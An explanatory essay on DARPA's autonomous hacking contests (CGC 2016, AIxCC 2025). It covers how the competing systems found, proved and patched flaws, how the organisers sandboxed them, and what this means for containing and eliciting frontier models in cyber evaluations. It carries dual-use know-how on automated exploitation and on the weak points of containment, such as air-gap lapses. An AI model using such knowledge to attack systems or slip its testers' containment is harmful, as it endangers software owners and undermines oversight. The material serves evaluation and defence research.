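# What autonomous hacking competitions show about containing and evaluating offensive AI

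## The two competitions and the tests that frontier models face today

In autonomous hacking competitions, programs search other software for security flaws, prove that the flaws are real and repair them, without human help once play begins. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research arm of the US Department of Defense, has run two of them. The Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC) ended in August 2016, when seven machines attacked one another's software in Las Vegas. The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) ran from 2023 to 2025, and its entrants could use large language models.

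The organisers of both competitions had to let a system with hacking skills attack a target, keep its effects inside the test, and then work out how good it was. AI companies and government institutes now face the same problem with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

### Flaws, patches and flags

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its owner never intended. A famous example is Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library. According to DARPA (2016), it was in many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years before anyone found it, and by then it had left an estimated half a million secure servers open to theft. It was fixed by a patch distributed in spring 2014. A patch is a change to the code that removes the flaw and, ideally, leaves everything else working. DARPA argued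 for automation because such flaws took too long to discover and patch, an average of ten months according to analysts' estimates it cited.

Security specialists practise their skills in a game called capture the flag. In its simplest form, the organisers post puzzles, each hiding a string of text (the flag) that a player can reach only by, say, breaking into a small program. SRLabs' *Competing at the DEF CON CTF Finals 2025* describes an attack-and-defence form, in which each team looks after its own computer running several flawed services. Teams steal flags from their rivals' services and patch their own. They also earn points for keeping their services running, so a team whose patch breaks a service forfeits those points. The best-known contest takes place every summer at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas.

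A cyber reasoning system (CRS), such as Mayhem, which won the Cyber Grand Challenge in 2016, is a program that does this work without human help. Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015), by a security firm that entered that contest, divides the job into three parts: reasoning about an unfamiliar program, proving that it has a flaw, and producing a defence. A proof of vulnerability (PoV) is an input or a program that triggers the flaw where a referee can see it happen, so the referee does not have to rely on the system's claim.

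Many security tools already automated parts of this in 2016. Andrew Carney, who managed AIxCC for DARPA, told AFCEA, a defence-electronics association, that those older tools handled single tasks and left a person to interpret the results and choose the next step. He said a CRS makes that choice too, with "no human in the loop."

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

Thirty-five teams had registered when DARPA launched the contest in 2014, and the number later rose to 104. Most teams funded themselves, while DARPA funded seven. Two dry runs reduced the number of teams, and 28 competed in the qualifying event on 3 June 2015 (DARPA, 2015).

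In the qualifier, every machine received the same 131 programs written for the contest and had 24 hours to find and fix their flaws. A contest for human experts usually involves about ten programs over 48 hours. Together the teams fixed all 590 flaws that the organisers knew about, but this total doesn't show how many any one machine fixed. Seven teams reached the final, each with $750,000 and thirteen months to prepare. They included a team of engineers from Raytheon, the defence contractor, and a University of Idaho team of one professor and one postdoctoral researcher.

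In the final on 4 August 2016, the seven machines played attack-and-defence capture the flag on an isolated network, using software that nobody had analysed before. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event, lists 96 rounds over nine hours and twelve minutes. DARPA's *CGC*, the agency's summary of the programme, gives "nearly twelve hours", which is either a mistake or includes time when the machines weren't playing.

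Mayhem took first place and $2 million for ForAllSecure, a start-up founded by security researchers from Carnegie Mellon University. Dark Reading's *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* reported that Mayhem led for most of the day and won even though it crashed more than halfway through. Xandra took second place and $1 million for TECHx, a team from the software company GrammaTech and the University of Virginia. Mechanical Phish took third place and $750,000 for Shellphish, a group of graduate students at Santa Barbara, though DARPA confirmed this only on 7 August after an extended check of the results. The other four finalists were Rubeus (from the team Deep Red), Galactica (CodeJitsu), Jima (CSDS) and Crspy (disekt).

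### Mayhem against the humans

The day after the final, the organisers of DEF CON's own capture-the-flag contest invited Mayhem to play against people, and ForAllSecure accepted. No machine had entered the contest before. Mike Walker, who managed the CGC for DARPA, said, "Any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking." He did expect the first few minutes to be worth watching, because speed would matter most then.

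Mayhem finished last of the fifteen teams, with 72,047 points in the organisers' published table (LegitBS, 2016). Its score was less than two per cent below that of the lowest-scoring human team, which had 73,368, and more than a third below that of the winners, PPP, who had 113,555. Mayhem had been ahead of human teams at several points in the contest. *Robot Hacking Games* (Cary, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that two teams trailed Mayhem during the first ten hours, before the humans pulled away.

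Last place is a better result than it sounds for a first attempt against some of the best teams in the world, but two details complicate that reading. Although Walker called the contest the humans' home turf, LegitBS's *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016) records that the organisers had adopted the CGC's game format that year, so the humans were competing in the machine's format. The totals also come from a rescoring LegitBS did after the contest, because the scoring software had failed to re-run teams' proofs of vulnerability in later rounds, contrary to what the organisers had told some of the teams. It would be unwise to read much into the exact gap of 1,321 points between the last two places.

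### China's Robot Hacking Games

DARPA never planned a second CGC. The agency uses a grand challenge to assess a field once and to attract interest in it. It moved its later work on automated attack and automated repair into separate programmes. Chinese officials had followed the contest since its announcement, and one influential policy adviser, Xu Guibao, compared Mayhem's brief lead over human teams to AlphaGo's victory at Go.

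China held its first Robot Hacking Game, openly modeled on the CGC, in Wuhan in late 2017. Twenty-two teams entered, including three from abroad. The National University of Defense Technology, a military academy, beat a field that included a former CGC finalist. Cary counted at least seven such competitions by September 2021, and the armed forces took a growing part in running them.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

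DARPA returned to the idea in 2023 with AIxCC, in partnership with the health research agency ARPA-H and with support from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. CGC machines had worked on compiled programs that the organisers wrote for the contest, whereas AIxCC systems worked on the source code of real open-source projects in C and Java, the sort of software that hospitals and utilities depend on. The systems no longer attacked one another, and instead had to find flaws, prove that they were real and repair them.

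The fullest account of the contest is Zhang, Park and colleagues' *SoK* (2026), which draws on the organisers' database and the finalists' code. One of its authors, Taesoo Kim, led the winning team, which may bias the paper's explanation of why that team won. Forty-two teams competed. A semifinal at DEF CON in August 2024 cut them to seven, and each received $2 million to continue, according to The Record's *DARPA announces $4 million winner of AI code review competition* (2025).

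The final ran for 142.7 hours, about six days, and the teams could not touch their systems in that time. Each system had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credit to spend across 53 challenge projects. DARPA announced the result at DEF CON on 8 August 2025. Team Atlanta won $4 million. Its members came from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, KAIST and POSTECH. Trail of Bits won $3 million and Theori, a group of researchers and security professionals from the United States and South Korea, won $1.5 million. That made a purse of $8.5 million for the final, against $3.75 million in 2016. Zhang and colleagues give the final scores:

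| Place | Team | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Team Atlanta | Atlantis | 392.8 |
| 2 | Trail of Bits | Buttercup | 219.4 |
| 3 | Theori | RoboDuck | 210.7 |
| 4 | All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | FuzzingBrain | 153.7 |
| 5 | Shellphish | Artiphishell | 135.9 |
| 6 | 42-b3yond-6ug | BugBuster | 105.0 |
| 7 | Lacrosse | Lacrosse | 9.6 |

Shellphish had come third in the 2016 competition, and Trail of Bits had entered its 2015 qualifier without reaching the final. Team Atlanta's lead needs careful interpretation, because several rival systems stopped working partway through and it built up most of that lead afterwards. Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43, according to the corrected count in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

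DARPA does not appear to have announced a third contest. CSAW's *Cyber Reasoning Challenge 2026* (2026), a student event with a first prize of $500, is the closest to a successor and uses Team Atlanta's evaluation software. Its starter kit contains two working systems for students to improve, both of which run on general-purpose coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. AI Village's *HalCTF*, announced for DEF CON 2026, is an attack-only contest in which entrants submit an AI agent that must capture flags on its own. All agents use the same central model service so that nobody can win by owning better hardware.

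### How frontier models come to be tested

A cyber evaluation tests how far a frontier model can get in attacking computer systems that testers have set up for the purpose. Some tasks are single capture-the-flag puzzles. Others take place on a cyber range, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes as a simulated network that experts build, with vulnerabilities arranged in a chain from the first point of entry onwards. Developers test their own models and also hire outside firms. AISI, a government body set up in 2023, had studied more than 30 systems by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the standards agency NIST and has agreements with developers that let it examine models before public release. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI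 Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator, is best known for measuring the length of tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take people. Developers use results like these to decide whether to release a model, to whom and with what safeguards, and governments use them to judge what attackers may soon be able to do. Results can also go into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In 2024, AISI published a template for arguing that a model lacks offensive cyber ability.

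That last argument is getting harder to make. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security firm that tested the model with OpenAI, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34. In December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult range AISI has built. AISI has cautioned that its ranges have lacked the active defenders and defensive tools of a well-guarded network, so beating one doesn't show that a model could break into a bank's network.

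### A machine for one game, and a general agent

ForAllSecure built Mayhem for the CGC, which Mayhem won. The version that ran in Las Vegas did little more than take compiled programs for DECREE, the contest's stripped-down operating system, and produce attacks and repaired copies. The AIxCC systems could do more because they used language models, but their builders still designed them around a short list of permitted submissions.

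Frontier models are built for general use rather than for cyber ranges. The same model drafts contracts and writes accounting software, and its skill at attack has grown along with its other skills. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees offensive ability increasingly as a by-product of general progress in autonomy and programming, more than as something developers set out to train.

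The change is visible in contests for humans, which general models have begun to enter. Anthropic entered its model Claude in several in 2025. Claude solved nothing in the DEF CON qualifier that April. In a June contest for technology companies, it solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and stood fourth, but it solved only two more in two days and fell to 39th of about 180 teams. Human teams had caught up with Mayhem after a fast start in 2016 in the same way, but by 2026 they did not always catch up. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) describes a system from Veria Labs that had several general models race to solve each challenge at that year's BSidesSF contest. The system solved all 52 and placed first among 688 teams, tied on points with fifteen others.

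The generality of frontier models creates two difficulties for testers that DARPA's referees largely avoided. The first is containment. A CGC referee could list nearly everything a machine was able to do in the game. Testers can't do this for an agent that has a command line and can write new programs, so they have to guard against actions they did not think of.

The other difficulty is getting the model to show what it can do, which is usually called elicitation. DARPA could leave this to the competitors, who had years to prepare and millions of dollars to gain from a good performance. With a frontier model, much of the work falls to the testers, who choose the tools, the instructions and the computing budget. A contest machine that performed below its ability cost its builders prize money, but if a frontier model does the same in an evaluation, its developer may release it with weaker safeguards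 than it needs. AISI found in 2026 that raising the usual cap on an agent's computing budget let agents solve harder tasks and also changed the measured pace of progress.

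## How the competing systems were built

In the 2016 final, the machines received each challenge program as a compiled file, without source code. A machine had to find an input that made the program fail, build a proof and a repaired copy, and decide whether to submit them. DARPA gave each of the seven finalists the same hardware, 64 servers with 1,280 processor cores and 16 terabytes of memory, so the machines differed mainly in their software.

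DARPA also made the programs easier to analyse than ordinary ones. Some analysis techniques require a tool to model every service the operating system offers to a program. Linux offers more than 300 of these services, known as system calls, while DECREE, the contest's own operating system, had seven. Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018) write in *Mechanical Phish*, an account of the machine they built, that this spared the teams much tedious engineering. Most of the programs were also small, and none needed outside libraries.

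### Looking for an input that fails

Mayhem, Xandra and Mechanical Phish, the three prize-winners, combined fuzzing with symbolic execution. Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs to see which make it fail. Xandra and Mechanical Phish used a free fuzzer called American Fuzzy Lop, which keeps any input that reaches a part of the program no earlier input reached, then makes small changes to that input. Over many runs, this produces inputs that the program accepts, even if nobody has described the input format to the fuzzer.

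Slides by Shellphish (2016), the team behind Mechanical Phish, use toy programs to show the limits of fuzzing. One program prints "You win!" for any number from 10 to 99, and a fuzzer soon finds one. Another requires a number whose square is 152,399,025. Only 12,345 works, and a wrong guess gives the fuzzer no information to improve the next one.

Symbolic execution handles the second program easily. It treats the input as an unknown, as in algebra, and follows the program along one path, recording the condition that each branch places on the input. A solver then computes an input that meets all the conditions. ForAllSecure's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software* calls the symbolic executor the core of Mayhem. However, symbolic execution is slow. Each new branch can double the number of paths, so a large program soon has far more paths than the technique can follow.

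Mechanical Phish combined fuzzing and symbolic execution in a component called Driller, which Phrack's *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (2017) describes in detail. After the fuzzer ran, symbolic execution retraced only the inputs the fuzzer had marked as interesting. Wherever it passed a branch the fuzzer had never taken, it used the solver to look for an input that would take it. Driller then returned the new inputs to the fuzzer for further changes. Trail of Bits used a similar loop in the 2015 qualifier and logged where its crashes came from. In a typical case, a recorded network session went to the fuzzer, then to symbolic execution, then back to the fuzzer, which produced the crash.

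Mayhem's builders began with symbolic execution, a favourite of academic researchers, and learned during the contest that looking for a single best technique was a mistake. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) reports that fuzzing found 67% of Mayhem's bugs and symbolic execution 33%. Those figures credit only the technique that made the final discovery. Brumley, who runs ForAllSecure, says symbolic execution contributed more than the 33% suggests, because it often reached a promising piece of code that the fuzzer then explored.

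Xandra's designers took particular care with the inputs that its search started from. During the final, DARPA sent the machines recordings of ordinary traffic to each program, which could soon number thousands of files. According to GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge*, many of these were repetitive and would have overwhelmed the slower tools. Xandra therefore used a modified copy of the fuzzer as a filter that passed on only the recordings that reached new code. Some programs also gave each visitor a random identifier and expected it back, so an old recording failed when Xandra replayed it. The filter looked for these identifiers and tried substituting fresh ones. Mechanical Phish avoided the problem by removing the randomness while it fuzzed.

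The approach suited Xandra, which was built for speed. GrammaTech said Xandra's 210 fuzzing units could perform 1.8 million operations a second. A team member rated its attack as average overall but unusually quick, saying that when Xandra found a working proof of vulnerability, it did so early and could collect points for longer.

Good starting inputs also helped Mechanical Phish in the human contest that followed. Shellphish had qualified for that contest too, and its members let the machine monitor their interactions with the programs. It used these sessions as starting points and reached flaws it could not have found without them. More than half of the flaws the combined team found came from the machine working on human input, according to Shoshitaishvili and colleagues.

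### From a crash to a proof and a patch

In the qualifier, a crash was enough to prove a flaw. In the final, a machine also had to show that an attacker could gain something from the flaw, so the teams built components to turn crashes into working proofs. Mechanical Phish's builders listed the kinds of crash they expected and wrote several routines for each, rather than looking for a general method. The machine tried these routines in turn until one worked. A quick component handled simple cases by trial and error, and a slower one used symbolic execution. Another looked for programs that leaked secret data without crashing.

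Mechanical Phish proved flaws in 15 of the 82 programs, more than any other machine; the next best proved flaws in 11. Its builders blame some of the misses on ordinary programming errors, but they also doubt that a list of routines can achieve much more. A human attacker often prepares the program's internal state before triggering a flaw. Mechanical Phish could not plan this preparation and relied on the fuzzer producing it by chance.

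A system could defend a program by repairing a particular flaw or by making the whole program harder to attack, and Mayhem did both. When a program arrived, Mayhem generated tests, produced a hardened copy and ran the tests on the copy to check that it still worked and had not become slow. When Mayhem found a bug, it added a safety check at that spot. It could then measure the several candidate patches for a program and choose among them.

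In the final, Mechanical Phish relied on general hardening and did not use what it had learned about particular flaws. It produced three replacements for each original program, of which the slowest was the least likely to be broken and the fastest, which was also optimised, the most likely. The organisers had compiled most of the programs without optimisation, so adding it could often offset all the slowdown from the protections. Mechanical Phish barely tested the replacements, feeding each a few fixed strings to see whether it crashed. In practice sessions, the team's speed measurements had differed from DARPA's by about ten percentage points, and the team had stopped trusting its own.

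Xandra added general protections and patched the places where its analysis had confirmed a crash. In the talk *A League of Extraordinary Machines*, Davidson, a member of the team, counts only one occasion when a rival got past these defences, involving one program in one round. Xandra achieved this even though it spent just 10% of its computing power on defence and 80% on attack, probably because a hardened copy takes little computing to make once the method exists, whereas a search for flaws can use up any amount.

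### Deciding what to submit

Even a good patch could lose points, because submitting it took the program out of play for a round and a slow replacement kept losing points after that. Brumley says that if a patch slowed a program by more than 5%, Mayhem might do better to leave the flawed original in place unless someone seemed to be attacking it. In Xandra, a component called GameMaster chose which replacements and proofs to submit and could withdraw a replacement that turned out badly.

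Mechanical Phish divided the work among components with fixed jobs. Meister scheduled the analysis, Scriba chose patches and proofs, and Ambassador sent them to the referee. The team had considered having Scriba patch a program only after Mechanical Phish found a way to attack it, reasoning that rivals would probably find the same attack. A few hours before the start, they switched to submitting every acceptable patch as soon as it was ready. They later recalculated the scores and found that patching only after finding an attack would have earned them 271,506 points and first place. A machine that did nothing would have scored 255,678, slightly more than Mechanical Phish did. These are the team's own simulations, which hold the rivals' behaviour fixed, but they suggest that the decision rule lost Mechanical Phish more points than any weakness in its analysis did.

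Davidson ranks the three machines among the seven finalists as follows:

| System | Defence | Attack | Keeping programs working and fast | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Xandra | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Mechanical Phish | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Nguyen-Tuong, Melski and colleagues, also from Xandra's team, give the same three ranks for their machine and add that it used the least power of any finalist. Mayhem's ranks are harder to interpret because it broke down partway through and stopped finding new attacks. That must have hurt its attack rank, but a machine that submits no patches also avoids the penalties of patching. Even so, the best attacker finished third, and the winner came close to last in both attack and defence.

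### Two routes to a proof in the AI Cyber Challenge

Nine years later, the AIxCC finalists received source code, but the programs were far larger. One of them, the network traffic inspection tool Wireshark, has 4.9 million lines of code. Team Atlanta had hoped to rely on existing analysis tools but found that even the best needed substantial work to handle software this large.

For each scored project, the organisers supplied one or more harnesses, short programs that pass an input to part of the project. A system had to find an input that made the project fail when passed through a harness. According to Zhang and colleagues, five of the seven finalists used two methods at once to find such inputs, while 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse used only fuzzing.

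One approach was to give the fuzzer better inputs. Five teams collected useful inputs from public databases before the contest. Most also had language models write new ones, usually as short Python scripts that generate an input when run. A model could read a harness, work out the input format and produce sensible starting inputs. Several systems used the model again when the fuzzer stalled, giving it the code that the fuzzer could not reach and asking for an input that would reach it.

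The other route began with the code. Language models and conventional analysis tools picked out places that looked faulty, and the system discarded the less convincing candidates. An agent, meaning a language model that can use tools and act on the results, then tried to write an input that would trigger the suspected flaw. Some teams split the job, with one agent working out how to reach the suspect code and another how to make it fail.

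If a model's input came close to triggering a flaw but failed, the fuzzer could take it over and change it. The fuzzer's records, in turn, showed the agents which parts of the code an input had reached. FuzzingBrain relied most heavily on its models. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, a comparison based on interviews with the teams and written before the results, estimates that the models directly produced about 90% of FuzzingBrain's proofs.

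### The patch loop

All seven AIxCC systems repaired flaws in much the same way. Each system diagnosed the cause, had a language model write a patch, and checked the result. If the check failed, the system sent the error messages back to the model for another attempt. Four teams used a separate component for diagnosis, so the model writing the patch started with an explanation of the flaw as well as a crash report.

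To check a patch, the systems rebuilt the project and ran the proof again to see whether it still caused a failure. Most also ran the project's own tests. FuzzingBrain and Shellphish also briefly fuzzed the patched program, in case the patch had blocked one input but left the flaw open to others.

Team Atlanta would describe a patch that passed the checks as only "likely correct", because a patch can stop a proof from working without repairing anything, for instance by catching every error at the program's entry point. The checks also limited how many attempts a system could make, since rebuilding and testing a large project could take more than ten minutes.

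Theori, FuzzingBrain and Lacrosse sometimes submitted patches for flaws they had not managed to prove. This let them try to fix flaws that are easy to see in the code but hard to trigger, though it meant working without the most useful check, a proof of the flaw. All three delayed these patches and limited how many they submitted.

### Four designs

Team Atlanta assumed that parts of its system, Atlantis, would fail. It therefore divided Atlantis into separate systems that shared as little as possible, so that a fault in one would not spread to the rest. Three of them looked for bugs. The one for C added a lot of monitoring code when it built a project, which the team considered risky. Another handled any language, added nothing to the build and relied more on language models. The third specialised in Java. Zhang and colleagues count eight patching agents of different designs, though the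 team itself mentions six. Atlantis stopped at the first valid patch any of them produced.

The team also varied how much it trusted a model. In some places, the model only supplied material to a fuzzer. In others, the system treated the model's guess about something like an input format as a hint, so a wrong guess only wasted time. Where the team trusted the model most, an agent explored the code on its own and wrote inputs meant to trigger a flaw.

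Trail of Bits gave its models much less freedom. Buttercup followed workflows its engineers had set in advance and used a model only where conventional tools fell short. For patching, it had separate agents to diagnose the flaw, fetch the relevant code, write the change and learn from failed attempts. Because each task was narrow, the team thought mid-priced models would be enough and avoided the most expensive reasoning models. Team Atlanta's tests give this some support, since GPT-4o-mini, a small model, often did better on its tasks than larger ones. Both teams were choosing among 2025 models, however, so the finding may not apply to later ones.

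Theori's system, RoboDuck, left most decisions to agents. It started from suspected bugs, thousands of which came from a conventional code analyser called Infer. Agents separated the plausible bugs from the false alarms, then tried to prove and patch them. The patching agent could ask a second agent questions about the code so that it could focus on the repair. Trail of Bits notes that Theori still held its agents to set procedures to keep them on task. RoboDuck earned more points than any other system for proving bugs in Java code, and earned them early in the final, while most of its rivals were still running. It was also willing to submit unproven patches, up to two for each proven one according to Trail of Bits, but this was less successful. Theori would have finished second without its penalty for inaccurate submissions.

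Shellphish aimed for breadth with Artiphishell, which had 53 components. The team wrote its own platform to start them when needed and carry results between them. One component, Grammar Guy, had a language model describe a program's input format and revise the description whenever records showed code the fuzzer still had not reached. Other components voted on which suspected bugs to pursue. Artiphishell collected all candidate patches and ranked them, whereas Atlantis took the first that worked. Zhang and colleagues judge that this breadth made Artiphishell less reliable and that it missed flaws simpler methods could handle.

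### What language models added

Zhang and colleagues ran a standard fuzzer by itself on the harnesses that led to planted flaws, to see what the finalists had achieved beyond ordinary fuzzing. They gave it 16 processor cores per harness and up to six hours, and counted a flaw as within its reach if any of three runs found it. The fuzzer missed 29 of the 63 planted flaws. Between them, the finalists proved 22 of those 29, 8 in C and 14 in Java.

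Fifteen of the 22 flaws were in challenges where the organisers pointed to a recent change in the code. A fuzzer can make little use of such a hint, but a language model can read the change and work out which input would reach it. Other flaws could be reached only by input in a strict format. Programs that read PDF files or spreadsheets reject nearly every file produced by random changes, but a model can learn the format from the code and write a valid file. Models also produced inputs that had to match a text pattern or decompress correctly before they reached the flaw.

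Crediting the language models with all 22 takes some inference, because the finalists combined many techniques and their logs seldom show which one led to a discovery. Zhang and colleagues point out that nearly every team ran parallel fuzzing and only a few improved it by conventional means, yet most teams found flaws that the fuzzer alone had missed. The clearest case is FuzzingBrain, which added only language models to basic parallel fuzzing and still proved several of these flaws.

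Unequal time limits weaken the comparison a little. The fuzzer had six hours, as did the systems for a challenge based on a code change, but the systems had twelve for a challenge that covered a whole project. A longer fuzzer run might have found some of the seven flaws in the whole-project challenges, but it is unlikely to have closed the gap in Java, where the fuzzer found only four flaws in all.

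The models achieved this at modest cost, with five of the seven teams spending less than a quarter of their language-model credit. But no finalist proved either of two flaws in curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, because doing so required carrying out encryption or similar calculations exactly. The models of the time made mistakes along the way, and Zhang and colleagues suggest giving them tools to check each step.

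### When a general agent replaces the pipeline

By 2025 some of this machinery was optional. Zhang and colleagues gave the proofs to Claude Code, which is not specialised in security, and it correctly repaired about half of the planted flaws. Such an agent can run an existing fuzzer or write a new one, choosing as it works.

In the competition systems, the builders had made most of those decisions beforehand. Mechanical Phish could start only the kinds of job that its programmers had defined. Ambassador was the only component that sent anything out, so anyone who wanted to know what the machine could send to the referee needed to inspect only that component.

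A general agent has no such component. It could use the same commands it needs for its task to look around the machine it runs on or contact another machine. Since an organiser can't list the agent's actions in advance, they have to limit it through the network and the permissions around it.

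## How the competitions isolated their systems

The word "sandbox" covers several different protections for testing hacking software. The CGC's organisers used four. They put a physical gap between the game network and the outside world. They wrote the challenge programs for DECREE, an operating system nobody else used. They let the machines act only through the referee, and they capped the time and memory each attack could use. AIxCC's organisers later kept some of these protections and dropped others.

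### The gap around the stage

The CGC machines were online during the months of preparation. Each team reached its servers through a gateway that also provided internet access, according to DARPA's *Event FAQ*. One team had its system text the members' phones whenever a practice match began. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2016) records that the agency did not object when the team asked if this was allowed.

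This access ended on 3 August 2016, the day before the final, when a deputy director at DARPA cut the cable. DARPA's *CFE Event Plan* (2016), the contingency plan for the final, required that before anyone certified the air gap, staff remove every wireless device from inside and disconnect every communications cable that crossed the wall. After that, no cable or digital media could go in. Only referees and officials appointed by DARPA could enter, and only after a security sweep.

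Part of the wall was glass, so the teams could watch their machines without reaching them. DARPA also told its electricians to leave all the cabling in view so spectators could see that the machines had no hidden electrical or digital inputs.

The gap was mainly there to keep people from helping the machines, which the rules forbade. The plan gives this purpose, while Advanced HPC, which supplied the hardware, presents the gap as a way to stop the racks making wireless connections and leaking data. The plan is the better guide because it came from the people who ran the contest. The months online also support the plan's account, since DARPA would hardly have left the machines connected for so long if it had feared that they would attack the internet.

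Until the final, the organisers had also kept the seven systems apart, in what they called sparring mode. The final was the first time the systems could interact inside the competition's infrastructure, and the plan warned that "unexpected results may occur". DARPA's *Event Information for Finalists* (2016) told teams that their systems might face several competitions after disconnection and would get no special notice when the final began.

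### Getting the game out to the audience

DARPA had put out 5,000 seats for the public, so the game data had to cross the air gap to reach the people making the visualisations. The organisers used a robot to move optical discs holding the data to a reader outside the gap, which sent the data on. The discs travelled only outwards, so nobody could use them to send anything back to the machines. DARPA called the arrangement an "observable data diode", after the electronic component that lets current flow in one direction.

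The audience watched a delayed and shortened version of the game. Play began at 9 a.m., while the public show ran from 5 to 8 p.m. The last round ended at 6.13 p.m., nearly two hours before the show was due to finish.

The crossing needed more improvisation than the plan suggests. DARPA's *CFE Event Log* (2016), the referees' running log, records that the backup robot failed about 45 minutes before the start. The referees tried to repair it, gave up, and went back to the primary robot, which passed its tests. The log also records a second data link out of the gap, although Communications of the ACM later described the robot as the only one. In round 50, the visualisation team asked for some data, and the referees exported it on a USB drive, which a cadet caught. The plan allowed other one-way transfers if the programme manager approved them, so this may not have broken any rule. But a USB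 drive can carry data in both directions, so it is a one-way link only if nobody brings it back.

On the evening of 3 August, the referees took in five discs from four teams, to be used to reinstall a system if its hardware failed badly. The teams had to write instructions that referees could follow alone, because DARPA would neither require nor allow the teams to help. The log doesn't record when the air gap was certified, so it is unclear whether these discs went in before the ban on digital media took effect.

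About a day after the final round, an official noticed that someone had breached the air gap. A power distribution box stood just inside the wall, and its cables ran out between two glass panels to audiovisual equipment. It had apparently been there for little more than an hour, and someone seems to have installed it because they needed electricity. Walker, the programme manager, let the box stay on condition that staff logged any work on it and that the official was present. The breach probably did no harm, because the contest was over and the cables carried only power, but the organisers were still checking the scores for third and fourth place.

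### An operating system that nobody else used

The air gap kept outsiders away from the game, and DECREE gave the outside world some protection from what the machines produced. DARPA (2014) called DECREE "incompatible with any other software in the world" when it launched the system. eWeek's *DARPA Contest Aims to Create Self-Defending Networks* explains that people could run malicious samples on DECREE without the risk of infecting other systems, because software made for it would not run on computers in ordinary use. For the same reason, a proof of vulnerability that left the building could not have attacked those computers.

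DECREE had its own file format for programs. Its seven services let a program allocate memory, free memory, wait for data, receive data, send data, get random numbers and stop. A program could not open, create or change files. Legitimate Business Syndicate (LegitBS), the group that ran DEF CON's human contest, compares a DECREE program to a mathematical function, since the same starting conditions and inputs should always give the same result. This made attacks easier to study, because an analyst could rerun one and expect the same result.

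DECREE also prevented programs and attacks from persisting between connections. It started a fresh copy of a program for each connection and destroyed that copy when the connection closed. Copies could not communicate with one another through shared memory, storage or the network, and a proof could not save information for its next attempt. An attacker on an ordinary network often uses one success to prepare the next, but in the CGC even a successful attack ended when the connection closed.

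These protections covered the challenge programs and the proofs. The cyber reasoning systems ran on ordinary servers with far more freedom, so DECREE did not confine them.

DECREE also depended on Linux. A program could make only seven kinds of request, but an ordinary Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, carried them out. A flaw in that kernel could have undermined everything built on it. When one team asked DARPA whether a way to make Linux under-report a program's memory use threatened the contest, DARPA replied that "DECREE is not Linux" but a specification, and that its version did not allow the trick. However, DARPA later described DECREE as a layer over an open-source operating system that was still receiving security patches.

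The incompatibility was also temporary. Trail of Bits announced in *Your tool works better than mine?* (2016) that, by August 2016, people could work with the challenge programs without installing DECREE. The firm wanted the programs to serve as a common test for security tools, most of which could not handle DECREE. The modified programs are public in a collection called *cb-multios*. Attacks from the contest were useless outside DECREE, but the methods that produced them carried over to ordinary software, and ForAllSecure went on to apply Mayhem's technology to it.

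### Acting through the referee

In a conventional attack-and-defence contest, players connect to their rivals' computers and run their own attacks. In the CGC, a machine uploaded its attack to the referee, who ran it. Thompson and Vidas, who both worked on the contest for about three years, call this a "brokered game" in *CGC Monitor* (2018), meaning that attackers and defenders had no direct connection.

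DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014) had suggested looser isolation, with each system administering its own networked computer and able to connect to those of other finalists. Either the design became stricter over the next two years or the wording was imprecise.

In the final, a machine could upload three kinds of file: a proof of vulnerability, a replacement program, or a set of rules for filtering incoming traffic. For each proof, the machine specified the program to attack, the opposing team and the number of attempts. Each machine also received a read-only copy of the traffic to its own defended computer. The organisers disguised where each connection came from, so a machine could not block a rival's address and had to judge traffic by its content.

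A proof uploaded in one round ran in the next. A replacement program ran two rounds after it was uploaded. In the round between, the service was down while the organisers inspected the program and gave rivals a copy. These delays helped the organisers vet uploads, which they had good reason to do because they were in what Thompson and Vidas call "the classic situation of running untrusted software".

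The machines could not connect to one another, but they received rivals' files through the referee and had to keep working after opening them. After the qualifier, one team found that some rivals' replacement programs disrupted its analysis software. The team acknowledged that the participation agreement explicitly allowed this, but asked for extra protection in the final. DARPA answered "No" and gave no reason. It had already listed six kinds of competitor-made input that a system might receive, including data sent by a rival's program.

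DARPA gave a similar answer to a team whose filter rules had overloaded the filtering device and slowed every program on its computer. The team wanted a separate virtual device for each program, so that a bad rule for one program could not affect the others. DARPA refused, saying that real defenders also have to share equipment under load.

### Limits on each attack

The referee could run only a limited number of attacks, so the organisers set fixed limits. In each round, a machine could have the referee run a proof up to ten times against each opponent's copy of a program. Each run, called a throw, could last 15 seconds and use 64 megabytes of memory. The challenge programs had the same time limit and 3 gigabytes of address space. The referee accepted proofs and filter rules of up to 10 megabytes each, and replacement programs of up to 50 megabytes.

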